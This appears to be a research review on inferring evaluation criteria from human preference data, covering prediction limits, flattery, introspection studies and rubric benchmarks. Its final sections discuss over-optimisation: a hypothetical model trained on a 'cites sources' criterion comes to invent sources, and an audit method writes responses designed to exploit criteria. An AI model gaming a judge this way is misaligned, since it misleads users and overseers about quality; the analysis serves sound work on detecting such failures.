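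Evidence that a criterion is an annotator's reason should show that the property changes her choice and that she is content with this. The two prediction tests are mainly useful for discarding bad candidates before looking for that evidence.

### Prediction stops at 66%

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports both kinds of prediction test on a large scale. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in human judgement being hard to replace. In HUMAINE, people talk to two anonymous models about anything they like, then say which was better overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics. The data run to June 2026 and include 23,707 participants in the UK and US and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

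Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from everything it could measure in the conversations, including length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from language models. Accuracy peaked at about 66%. Using a judge that read both conversations directly changed this by only about one percentage point, even when its prompt included the same person's earlier reasoning.

Prolific then tried something close to what a proposer does. It showed a model which conversation had won, asked it to explain why, and condensed the explanations into features such as "personalises to user", "cites named sources" and "commits to a recommendation". When the features were scored without revealing the winner, they made predictions 1.4 points worse. Prolific concludes that the model's explanations were after-the-fact rationalisations.

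Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric also start from explanations of known choices, so this result is a good reason to test such explanations with a blind judge before trusting them. People may still care about these qualities. In a separate analysis, Prolific found that conversations with higher scores for fitting the user's situation won more often. The new features may have duplicated information the predictor already had, or the blind judge may have scored them badly.

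Prolific cautions that the other 34% of choices may contain signal that its methods can't extract, or may reflect people's inconsistency, and that only a retest could separate the two. It plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice.

If people repeat more than 66% of their choices, the predictors must be missing something stable, because a person's first choice would then predict the second better than they do. If people repeat only about 55%, the predictors have nothing stable left to find, because that is the rate we would expect if everyone picked their settled favourite 66% of the time on every pair (0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55). A result between 55% and 66% would not settle the question. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices, which hints that predictors could do somewhat better than 66%, though their task was different.

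Prolific also offers a reason to think 66% is a natural limit, but it compares explained variance with accuracy, which are different measures. A single factor, roughly a general sense of which model was better, explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings people gave, and Prolific thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. But a coin flip explains 0% of the variance in people's choices and still gets 50% of them right. If the factor explains 65% of the variance in the overall rating, its correlation with that rating is √0.65 = 0.81. Someone who knew the factor exactly would then name the winner about 80% of the time, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The factor also comes from the ratings and not from the conversations, so it can't limit what can be learned from the conversations.

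The four separate ratings seem to be poor evidence of people's reasons. Someone who likes a model overall may rate it higher on everything (a halo effect). The most informative votes may be the roughly 17% in which a person preferred one model overall but rated the other higher on at least one quality, because these show what the person was willing to give up.

### Flattery and substance

Prolific also estimated how much particular properties help a response win. In the table, an odds ratio of 1.2 means that a lead of one standard deviation in a property multiplies the odds of winning by 1.2. The last column adjusts for each model's overall strength.

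| Property | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the adjusted figures, a lead in substance raises a model's chance of beating an otherwise equal model from 50% to 56%, while a lead in flattery raises it to 53%. In another count, about 2.5 times as many wins went to more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering as to less effective answers with one of those advantages.

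About 60% of flattery's apparent effect disappears after the adjustment, probably because the models with higher flattery scores tended to be the stronger ones. A proposer that reads pooled votes could therefore give flattery credit for wins that had other causes. Prolific's explanation is that some weak models happen to be sycophantic, but that would have the opposite effect. Weak models lose more often, so pooling their votes would make flattery look less attractive than it is.

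The adjusted figure is still observational, and a more flattering answer may also be warmer or more encouraging. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only the flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time. With 100 pairs, their experiment couldn't have distinguished 53% from 50%, so the two results are compatible. Flattery may slightly affect many people's choices, though few of them would endorse it as a reason.

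### Can people say why they chose?

If a model's explanations are unreliable, asking the annotators for their reasons may not help much. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people's explanations of their own choices are less informative than they seem. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

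In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. The teacher's accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found these traits irritating. They insisted that the traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had made the traits seem irritating. HUMAINE's participants could make the same mistake if they cited a model's communication style to explain an overall preference.

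Nisbett and Wilson propose that people often explain a choice by asking themselves what would usually cause one like it and giving a plausible answer, without examining their own thinking at all. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect them.

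The participants' explanations of their intelligence ratings correlated at 0.94 with the details' true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. The participants' correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility, and the observers were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson therefore say that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

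The same standard is useful for learned criteria. If Dana endorses "prefers the accurate answer", we learn little about what distinguishes her, because a stranger could have guessed that she would.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the stocking buyers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that the theory was impossible to falsify as stated and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that people did have some access to their reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access, instead of whether they have it at all.

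A more recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could be right that she chose the last pair because it seemed softer, yet not know that its position made it seem softer. Both facts matter to someone writing criteria, because "softer" may be the standard she was trying to apply, but one would have to change the pair's position to alter her choice.

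### Fitting weights to an expert's judgements

Psychologists also have a method for inferring reasons from decisions without asking anyone. Kenneth Hammond pioneered it by studying how clinicians use the information in front of them, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, recount. The method became known as judgement analysis or policy capturing. An expert judges many cases, each described by the same few numbers, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements:

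judgement = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

The Xs are the pieces of information, such as test scores, and the As are their weights. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, considers a judgement process adequately described when such a model predicts the judgements well. ("Paramorphic" means that the model can match what an expert decides without copying how the expert thinks.)

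Hoffman uses the example of judging people's intelligence from their school record and their father's IQ, which tend to go together. Suppose that a judge looks only at the school record. If its correlation with the judgements is 0.9 and its correlation with the father's IQ is 0.8, then the father's IQ will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the judgements, although the judge ignored it. Tested separately, as most methods test criteria, both would look like good explanations. A regression that includes both gives the father's IQ a weight of

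(0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

and correctly credits the school record alone. With only 30 cases, however, chance can push that zero up or down by about 0.3. The regression also needs the true cause to be on the list. Hoffman ensured this by restricting the judge to a fixed set of numbers, which nobody can do with a written answer.

Weights are also hard to recover because predictions depend little on them. Suppose someone judges options on three unrelated qualities, with weights of 6, 3 and 1. A model that weights all three equally would still choose the same option in about 82% of pairs. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights can predict outcomes better than human judges. A set of criteria can therefore predict well even if its weights are quite wrong about what matters most to the annotators.

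Many studies compared fitted weights with the weights experts said they used, and often found large differences. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that such studies compare two reconstructions of how the expert decides, one from the expert's decisions and one from the expert's description. A mismatch may mean that the expert lacks insight or that one of the reconstructions is poor. Similarly, if an annotator rejects a learned criterion, either the annotator or the criterion could be wrong.

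Nisbett and Wilson noticed that these studies usually found at least some agreement between stated and fitted weights. They attributed this to training, since clinicians and stockbrokers learn explicit rules about what to consider and can recite them. Similarly, when annotators work from written guidelines, like those in *CritiQ*, their endorsement of a criterion may only show that they remember the instructions.

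### Better evidence for self-knowledge

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest modern evidence that people can report their reasons. Participants made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films, using a table of nine attributes for each option. They then said how much each attribute had influenced them. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute.

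The correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. New participants studied all 100 of one person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. Their average correlation was lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. These observers had much the same job as a proposer, which reads someone's choices and infers what they care about. The choosers knew something that the observers couldn't work out from the choices.

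This result doesn't contradict the stocking study. The homes' attributes were labelled and were plausible reasons for choosing, while the position of the stockings was neither labelled nor plausible. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that aren't listed in a table, and they had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Annotators are therefore probably more reliable when they say they care about clear instructions than when they deny that length or order affected them.

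The study also gives reason for caution about small samples. Morris and colleagues chose 100 trials because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights and shortcuts accurately took that many, even with the nine attributes known in advance. A proposer with 30 pairs has less data and must also discover the attributes.

### Letting people correct the inferences

If choices and explanations are each unreliable on their own, one can combine them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, turn a model's inferences about a person into sentences that the person can correct. The method first finds a set of qualities that might matter:

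1. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It doesn't see anyone's choices.
2. The model condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "humor intensity" for films.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores.
4. A regression finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best matches each dimension's scores.

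The system can then describe a person by ten weights, one for each dimension. After each choice, it shows up to three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". In one version of the experiment, participants affirm or remove each sentence. In another, they move it along a five-step scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love". The final weights θ minimise

−Σ log P(each choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

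The first term fits the weights to the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by the person's feedback, and μ sets how strongly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of the participants gave no feedback, a third affirmed or removed sentences, and a third used the scale. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fitting.

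| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding "affirm or remove" feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gain in the first row is weaker evidence for the named dimensions than it may seem, because random directions are easy to beat. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. These did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. For films, then, the main advantage of naming the dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

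Feedback helped most after a few choices, when the choices provided the least information about the person. After all 20 choices, the gap between the models with and without feedback was smaller. This is encouraging for anyone with few pairs, since making a correction takes a participant less effort than comparing another two long answers.

For films, adding participants' feedback to their profiles changed the accuracy of predicting their choices by −0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Participants still clearly preferred the profile with their feedback to the one without it, and this preference was more than twice as strong as for dilemmas, where the same kind of feedback did improve accuracy.

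They may have recognised their own corrections in the profile, which would make it seem more accurate. People can also be persuaded that a description fits them. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants choose the more attractive of two faces, are secretly given the other, and then explain why they preferred it. Someone who defends a choice they never made might also affirm a plausible sentence about their taste, even if it is wrong. A simple check would be to add a few sentences inferred from another participant to the profile and see how often people affirm those.

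A more charitable explanation is that the profile describes what people value in films, while people chose in the task what they would rather watch right now. Someone can sincerely value historical authenticity and still want to watch a comedy tonight. In that case, the endorsement would be right about the person's standards even though it didn't improve the predictions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also generated 15 dimensions for chatbot answers but didn't test them with participants. One of these dimensions is "sustainability". Community Alignment's annotators seemed to dislike sustainability because it came up in answers that strayed from the question. Someone who had just rejected an answer that lectured them about second-hand clothes could remove the sentence saying that they aren't into sustainability, which would provide evidence about their reasons that the choice alone couldn't.

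## Do criteria that people write themselves work better?

Participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment could correct only the sentences that a model had written about them. Asking people to write the criteria themselves is more direct. People have limited knowledge of their own reasons, but a proposer given only their choices may have even less information about those reasons.

### A thousand people's criteria

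OpenAI tried this with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) showed them requests on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The requests came from the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public opinion with the company's rules for its models.

Each person saw up to 20 requests. For each one, they ranked four answers that a model had written from different points of view, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate criteria of their own. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out unusable entries such as "I like this", which left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

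The scoring method gives individual contributors a lot of influence. An answer that satisfies a criterion earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that a participant added has only that participant's rating, because nobody else saw it. If that rating is 10, the criterion is also worth 10 × 1 = 10.

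The full lists often contain contradictions. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version, CoVal-core. They used a model to merge similar criteria and keep up to four of the highest-rated ones that don't conflict, with some human review. They acknowledge that this often favours the dominant views among the participants.

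To test the criteria on new answers, 982 people (685 of the original participants and 297 new ones) ranked three answers to each of up to 20 requests, from a set of 140. One answer was the crowd's favourite from the first study. A model had rewritten the second to meet more of the criteria and the third to be clearer and more helpful in general.

Raters preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, whether or not they had taken part in the first study. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings into a single ranking for each request, the scores agreed with it on 75% of pairs using the full lists of fifteen criteria and 76% using the short lists of four.

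### Why 60% and 75% are both right

The first figure counts every person who disagrees with the majority as an error, even when the score has found the more popular answer. Suppose that 72% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, and that the score identifies this answer 75% of the time. It then matches a single person's choice

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of the time. A perfect score would manage only 72%.

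Under the same assumptions, two raters would agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), so the score, at 61%, would predict a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice does. But the score's errors may fall mostly on pairs that divide people evenly. If people split 50–50 on the quarter of pairs that the score gets wrong, and 65% choose the same option on each of the rest, the score would still predict 61% of choices. Two raters would then agree only 53% of the time, and no score could do better than 61%. So the criteria did about as well as a second rater or somewhat better, and their accuracy was between 0 and 11 points below the best possible.

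Surprisingly, the criteria did worse on the answers that people had read just before writing the criteria. Scores from the full lists matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs of these answers, and scores from the short lists matched it on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with those from the follow-up, because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But the wider range should have made the original test easier, since they also found that larger gaps in score predict people's choices better.

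A more likely explanation is how the answers within each set differed. The original four took different points of view, while the follow-up compared a popular answer with two attempts to improve it. Many of the criteria can be met by adding something, such as statistics or examples, so an improved answer tends to score higher. People may also prefer it simply because it is better written or more complete. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how well length or a judge without the criteria would have predicted the same rankings. The 61% may be the more relevant figure for choosing between answers that express different values, which CoVal was designed to study.

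### Criteria written before anyone sees the answers

CoVal's participants wrote their criteria after ranking the answers, so some may have been describing an answer they already liked. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by showing annotators only the request. Two annotators independently wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only what both supported. The criteria include requirements that the user left unstated, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

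Two people then judged 100 pairs of responses using either these criteria or a list written by Gemini. Gemini judged the same pairs with the same lists. The table shows how often each judge's choices matched the original human labels.

| Judge | Human-written criteria | Gemini-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Scores fell by 31 points with human judges and 29 points with Gemini as the judge when Gemini's criteria replaced the human-written ones. They fell by only 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced the human judges.

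One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written criteria require the response to notice that the interest rate is missing and ask for it. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour a response that assumes a 3% rate over one that asks the user for the rate.

Gemini, like the human writers, saw only the request and didn't learn its criteria from preference pairs. The experiment therefore shows that people were better than a model at anticipating what would separate two responses, but not that they would beat a model that had read some human choices. Support Vector Rubrics almost matched the human-written criteria on this benchmark after learning from tens of thousands of preference pairs. Such pairs can evidently close most of the gap, but nobody has shown that a few dozen are enough. Zhang and colleagues list a score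 of 56.8% for Auto-Rubric, but they describe the criteria in that part of their experiment as coming from the request alone.

The choice of pairs also puts models at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues looked for complicated requests, pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, and cases in which model judges had reasoned badly. Seven unguided judges scored between 38.8% and 57.3% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Selecting cases that mislead models will tend to make the criteria models write look worse, but not the criteria people write, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

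There is also no result for people judging without criteria. If the two evaluators would have been right 90% of the time without a list, the human-written list hardly helped them, and the main finding is that people will follow a bad list against their better judgement.

Still, the human-written criteria clearly helped the models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of them, picked at random for each request, and 85.3% with up to eight. Sampling as many as 32 model-written lists left its score at about 57%. The models wrote plenty of criteria but often missed the ones that mattered. Across five methods for generating criteria, 54% to 76% of the items matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinations, which is a little harsh, because a criterion can be sensible without being one of the few essentials that two annotators and a reviewer agreed on.

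People can also know details that a model leaves out of its criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) drew its criteria from workshops with members of the communities whose artefacts appeared in the images. The criteria for a picture of a mridangam, a South Indian drum, include the black circle on its drumhead, which the model-written criteria omitted. Labels based on the communities' criteria matched the participants' majority judgement on over 80% of images, although the participants had seen these images in the workshops. Thirty preference pairs would reveal the importance of the black circle only if some of the drums had one and others didn't.

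### When experts' comparisons beat experts' criteria

Criteria written by specialists did much worse in *JudgmentBench*, which tested them on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions for each task, with instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers compared the versions in pairs on some tasks. On others, they scored each version against a detailed rubric that other legal experts had written for that task.

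| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| How often the version meant to be better came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap between the methods looks far larger in the second row because pooling removes a lot of individual error. For each task, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they err independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps much less with a method that is right only 54% of the time.

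The rubrics did poorly largely because they seldom separated the versions. On single criteria, two versions of different quality earned the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. These ties may be fair, since a rubric lists what a piece of work has to contain, and an "intermediate" memo may contain it all. The intended order is also only what the researchers told Claude to produce. When they checked it with GPT-5.4, it preferred the "excellent" version to the "good" one 69% of the time.

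### How much of the advantage is length?

The version intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker version to be longer than the better one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, using the rewritten versions.

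The excellent version had won 70.3% of these comparisons. Now it won 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the difference:

(70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent version's original 20.3-point lead over chance. If the lengths were equal, the remaining 7 points would give the excellent version 57% of the wins. That is close to the 54.2% from rubric scores, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the lawyers didn't score the lengthened documents against the rubrics. The estimate is also rough, since the share of the lead that length doesn't explain could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

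The lengthened versions may really have been more useful, since a longer memo can cover more risks. But lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the version that was meant to be better 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years' experience did so only 55.7% of the time. If the extra length had mostly been extra quality, we would expect the most experienced lawyers to notice it. There were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence. Length could also explain some of the time saved, since lawyers can see at a glance which document is longer.

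### Can a standard be put into words at all?

The researchers suggest that lawyers may recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgement without being able to list them in advance. If so, any written standard will leave out part of what experts value, whoever writes it.

That may be true, but JudgmentBench is weak evidence for it, because the two methods differ in more than the use of words. The lawyers making comparisons saw two documents side by side, while those using a rubric scored one at a time. In *CriterAlign*, judges did worse when they scored programs separately than when they compared them on each criterion. Having lawyers compare two memos with the rubric in front of them would test whether words are the problem. JudgmentBench proposes something similar for future work.

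The results for AI judges suggest that point deductions can be part of the problem. GPT-5.4's average rubric score was higher for the excellent version than for the intermediate one on only 37% of tasks. The better versions earned more points for their content but also lost more for errors and irrelevant material, perhaps because longer documents contain more to object to. Without the deductions, the figure rose to 83%. For the human lawyers, removing deductions raised it only from 57% to 63%.

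The length experiment also suggests that comparisons can reveal preferences that people could easily put into words but would leave out of a rubric. Legal experts would be unlikely to list "prefers the longer memo" because they wouldn't want to defend it as a standard. But someone has to write the preference down before the lawyers can decide whether they accept it. This is a good reason to collect both comparisons and written criteria, and to be suspicious when they disagree.

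### Learning from comments in the margin

Reviewers often explain their judgments without being asked for criteria. For example, a supervisor reading a thesis proposal might mark a phrase and write "Citation needed!" next to it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses such comments instead of preference pairs.

A proposer reads the comments and writes a list of criteria. For each one, it describes when the criterion applies, what to say, and how it differs from similar criteria, and it gives some examples. A second model then sees a passage that a reviewer marked and uses the criteria to predict the comment. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail. The proposer sees each prediction next to the real comment and the criteria that led to the prediction, and revises the list. After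 ten rounds, Yoshida and colleagues keep the version that does best on a separate set of comments.

The table shows average scores on new documents. In the last row, the model gets three similar past comments instead of a list of criteria.

| Given to the model | Research proposals | Student essays | Seven sets of synthetic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 |
| First draft of the criteria | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 |
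| Revised criteria | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 |
| Three similar comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 |

Most of the improvement is on the synthetic comments, which a model wrote by applying an existing rubric to model-written documents. Those comments follow explicit criteria, so another model can recover the criteria fairly well. On comments from real reviewers, the criteria added only 0.4 and 0.7 points. The result for research proposals varied between runs by more than these gains.

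The proposals are the closest case to learning from a few dozen pairs. The proposer had 118 comments by a single reviewer on seven drafts. Its first list had five criteria, about missing citations, unscientific tone, overly broad questions, unexplained theories and vague methods. The revised list had nine, including one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. These criteria are sensible, but most supervisors would probably suggest the same ones.

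The reviewer's particular judgements were harder to predict. One student had written that a method needs a lot of computing power. The reviewer replied that it needs this for training but not in use, and asked whether that might be an advantage. The model's predicted comment praised the student for acknowledging the constraint. The predicted comment was on the right topic, but the model could not have worked out this reviewer's view of computing power from any general criterion.

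### What does a sentence add to a choice?

Yoshida and colleagues don't compare comments with bare choices, so their experiment doesn't show how many pairs a comment is worth, but we can estimate this roughly. At the 0.19 bits per choice calculated earlier for a fairly consistent annotator, picking one criterion out of 50 takes about 30 choices. A single comment that correctly names the criterion is enough. If the comment is right only half the time, and otherwise names one of the other 49 criteria at random, it still conveys about 1.8 bits, as much as nearly ten choices.

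This probably overstates the value of explanations, because people's mistakes about their reasons are biased towards whatever sounds plausible. If everyone says "it was more accurate", the thirtieth comment adds almost nothing to the first. A specific comment adds much more. When a nurse says that she chose a discharge leaflet because it lists the symptoms to watch for, she separates that reason from a preference for length, which choices alone may never do.

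A sentence is less useful for deciding how much a criterion matters. We can't tell from the nurse's remark whether she would still choose the leaflet if it were twice as long or had a mistake in the dosage. CoVal's participants could give a number from −10 to 10, but if someone gives 8 to "cites evidence" and 6 to "stays neutral", we still don't know whether they would prefer an answer that only cites evidence or one that only stays neutral. Choices between such answers are better evidence of how much each criterion matters.

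With thirty pairs, I would ask for a sentence with every choice, treat the sentences as candidate criteria, and keep the ones that predict the choices. For pairs set aside for testing, both the sentences and the choices have to stay hidden from the proposer. Hitzig and colleagues collected rankings and criteria from the same people, so they could measure how much the written criteria help. One proposer would see only the rankings and another would also see the criteria, and both lists would be tested on how well they predict rankings that neither proposer had seen.

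## Do the criteria still track quality once models are trained to satisfy them?

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from responses by models that had not been trained to satisfy the criteria. But developers often want criteria so they can train models on them, with the judge's scores as the reward. Training then reinforces whatever scores well, which can include kinds of response that never appeared in the preference pairs.

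In a hypothetical example, a developer learns the criterion "cites sources" from pairs of answers to medical questions, then trains a model on it. The model can write answers with no sources, real sources or made-up ones. Answers with made-up sources score slightly higher than those with real ones, because the model can make up sources that fit the answer perfectly.

| Kind of answer | Judge's score | True quality | Share at first | Share midway | Share at the end |
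|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 0 | 3 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Real sources | 0.8 | 6 | 39% | 90% | 0% |
| Invented sources | 1 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The average score climbs from 0.32 to 0.82 and then to 1. Average quality rises from 4.2 to 5.5, then falls to 1.

At the start of training, when the criterion scores one of two randomly drawn answers higher, that answer is the better one 96% of the time. Midway through, the only pairs with different scores are those with one answer citing real sources and one citing invented sources, and the criterion always scores the invented sources higher. Thirty random pairs from the start of training would have a 55% chance of including no invented sources, so they might have given no warning of this failure.

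Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising but quality falls. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximation that shows when it begins. Over one small step of training,

change in quality ≈ η × average of (quality × advantage)

where η is the step size, and a response's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same request. The average covers the responses the model is producing at that moment. In the example it is +0.55 at first and −0.09 midway. Pairs collected before training can only show that the first number is positive.

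Guo and colleagues' selection of training text is a milder search, since it can only pick from documents that already exist.

### Attacking the criteria before training

PReMISE, from Amazon, finds criteria in preference pairs. It also audits criteria from any source, including by testing how easily a response can exploit them. A model first reads 1,000 pairs and lists 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each. It then merges similar criteria over several rounds, but only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, so accuracy about biology stays separate from accuracy about the database language SQL. On UltraFeedback, merging cut a pool of 3,151 criteria to 711. Only 40 of those combined at least ten of the original criteria, and the final 20 were chosen from those 40.

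The audit has four parts. The first checks form, with three models voting on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is consistent and concrete, has a clear scope, and can be applied using only the conversation. The second measures reliability, including how well different judges agree, how often a judge's verdict changes when it is asked again, and whether paraphrasing a criterion changes the scores. The third measures fit to human preferences, including a judge's accuracy on new pairs, how many of the criteria apply to a typical request, and how many separate qualities they measure.

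In the last part, the exploit test, one model writes 500 responses for each criterion that are meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response is an exploit or is actually good. The exploit rate is the share of responses that score at least 7 and that the third model labels as exploits. In Roy and colleagues' example, a judge that favours "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30.

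The audit covered six methods on four collections of preference pairs. Two are new here. AutoRule extracts rules from a reasoning model's explanations of people's choices, and AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, without human choices. The table gives averages, except that the column on how many criteria apply covers only UltraFeedback.

| Method | Form (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Criteria that apply to a typical request (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) | Exploit rate (%) |
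|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 63 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 3 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 40 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 75 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 82 | 68.2 | 33.0 |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 58 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| PReMISE, repaired against exploits | 4.39 | 0.52 | 58 | 64.9 | 36.0 |

No method scores best on every measure. Roy and colleagues emphasise that PReMISE's 20 criteria apply to many requests and still measure about 15 separate qualities, but PReMISE's judge was the least accurate of the six.

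Agreement between judges is poor evidence that criteria are hard to exploit, because judges can read a criterion the same way even when that reading is easy to satisfy dishonestly. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 69% of attacks succeeded against Inverse Constitutional AI's criteria and 30% against AgentEval's, although agreement was 0.81 for both.

Auto-Rubric's judge was the most accurate, although the average criterion applied to only 3% of requests, so a typical request had fewer than one relevant criterion out of 20. The paper's appendix also reports accuracy without any criteria, for three judges with two prompts each. Excluding one of the six combinations, in which the judge often gave no usable answer without criteria, average accuracy was 68.7% with no criteria, 68.7% with Auto-Rubric's and 68.5% with PReMISE's best list. So neither list helped much, and Auto-Rubric's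 may have scored well because its criteria rarely applied and the judge made most decisions without them.

This also makes its low exploit rate less reassuring. Roy and colleagues say that criteria that seldom apply give an attacker little to exploit. But a model trained with such a list would mostly learn to satisfy the judge's own preferences, which the exploit test misses because it attacks only the written criteria.

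The paper similarly attributes PReMISE's higher exploit rate to its precise criteria, which give an attacker a specific target. For example, if a criterion requires evidence, a response can include something that only looks like evidence. Precision can't be the whole explanation, though, because Inverse Constitutional AI's short, general rules were the easiest to exploit.

### Closing the loopholes

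To repair a criterion, PReMISE shows a model some successful exploits, along with other responses that the judge scored correctly or incorrectly. The model then proposes edits from a fixed list of seven kinds. For example, an edit can add an instruction not to reward bullet points that add no content, or limit the score to 2 out of 5 if a response contains a false claim. No criterion may exceed 150 words, which prevents the kind of growth seen in CritiQ's longest criteria. PReMISE keeps an edit only if, on separate data, it lowers the exploit rate without reducing agreement between judges.

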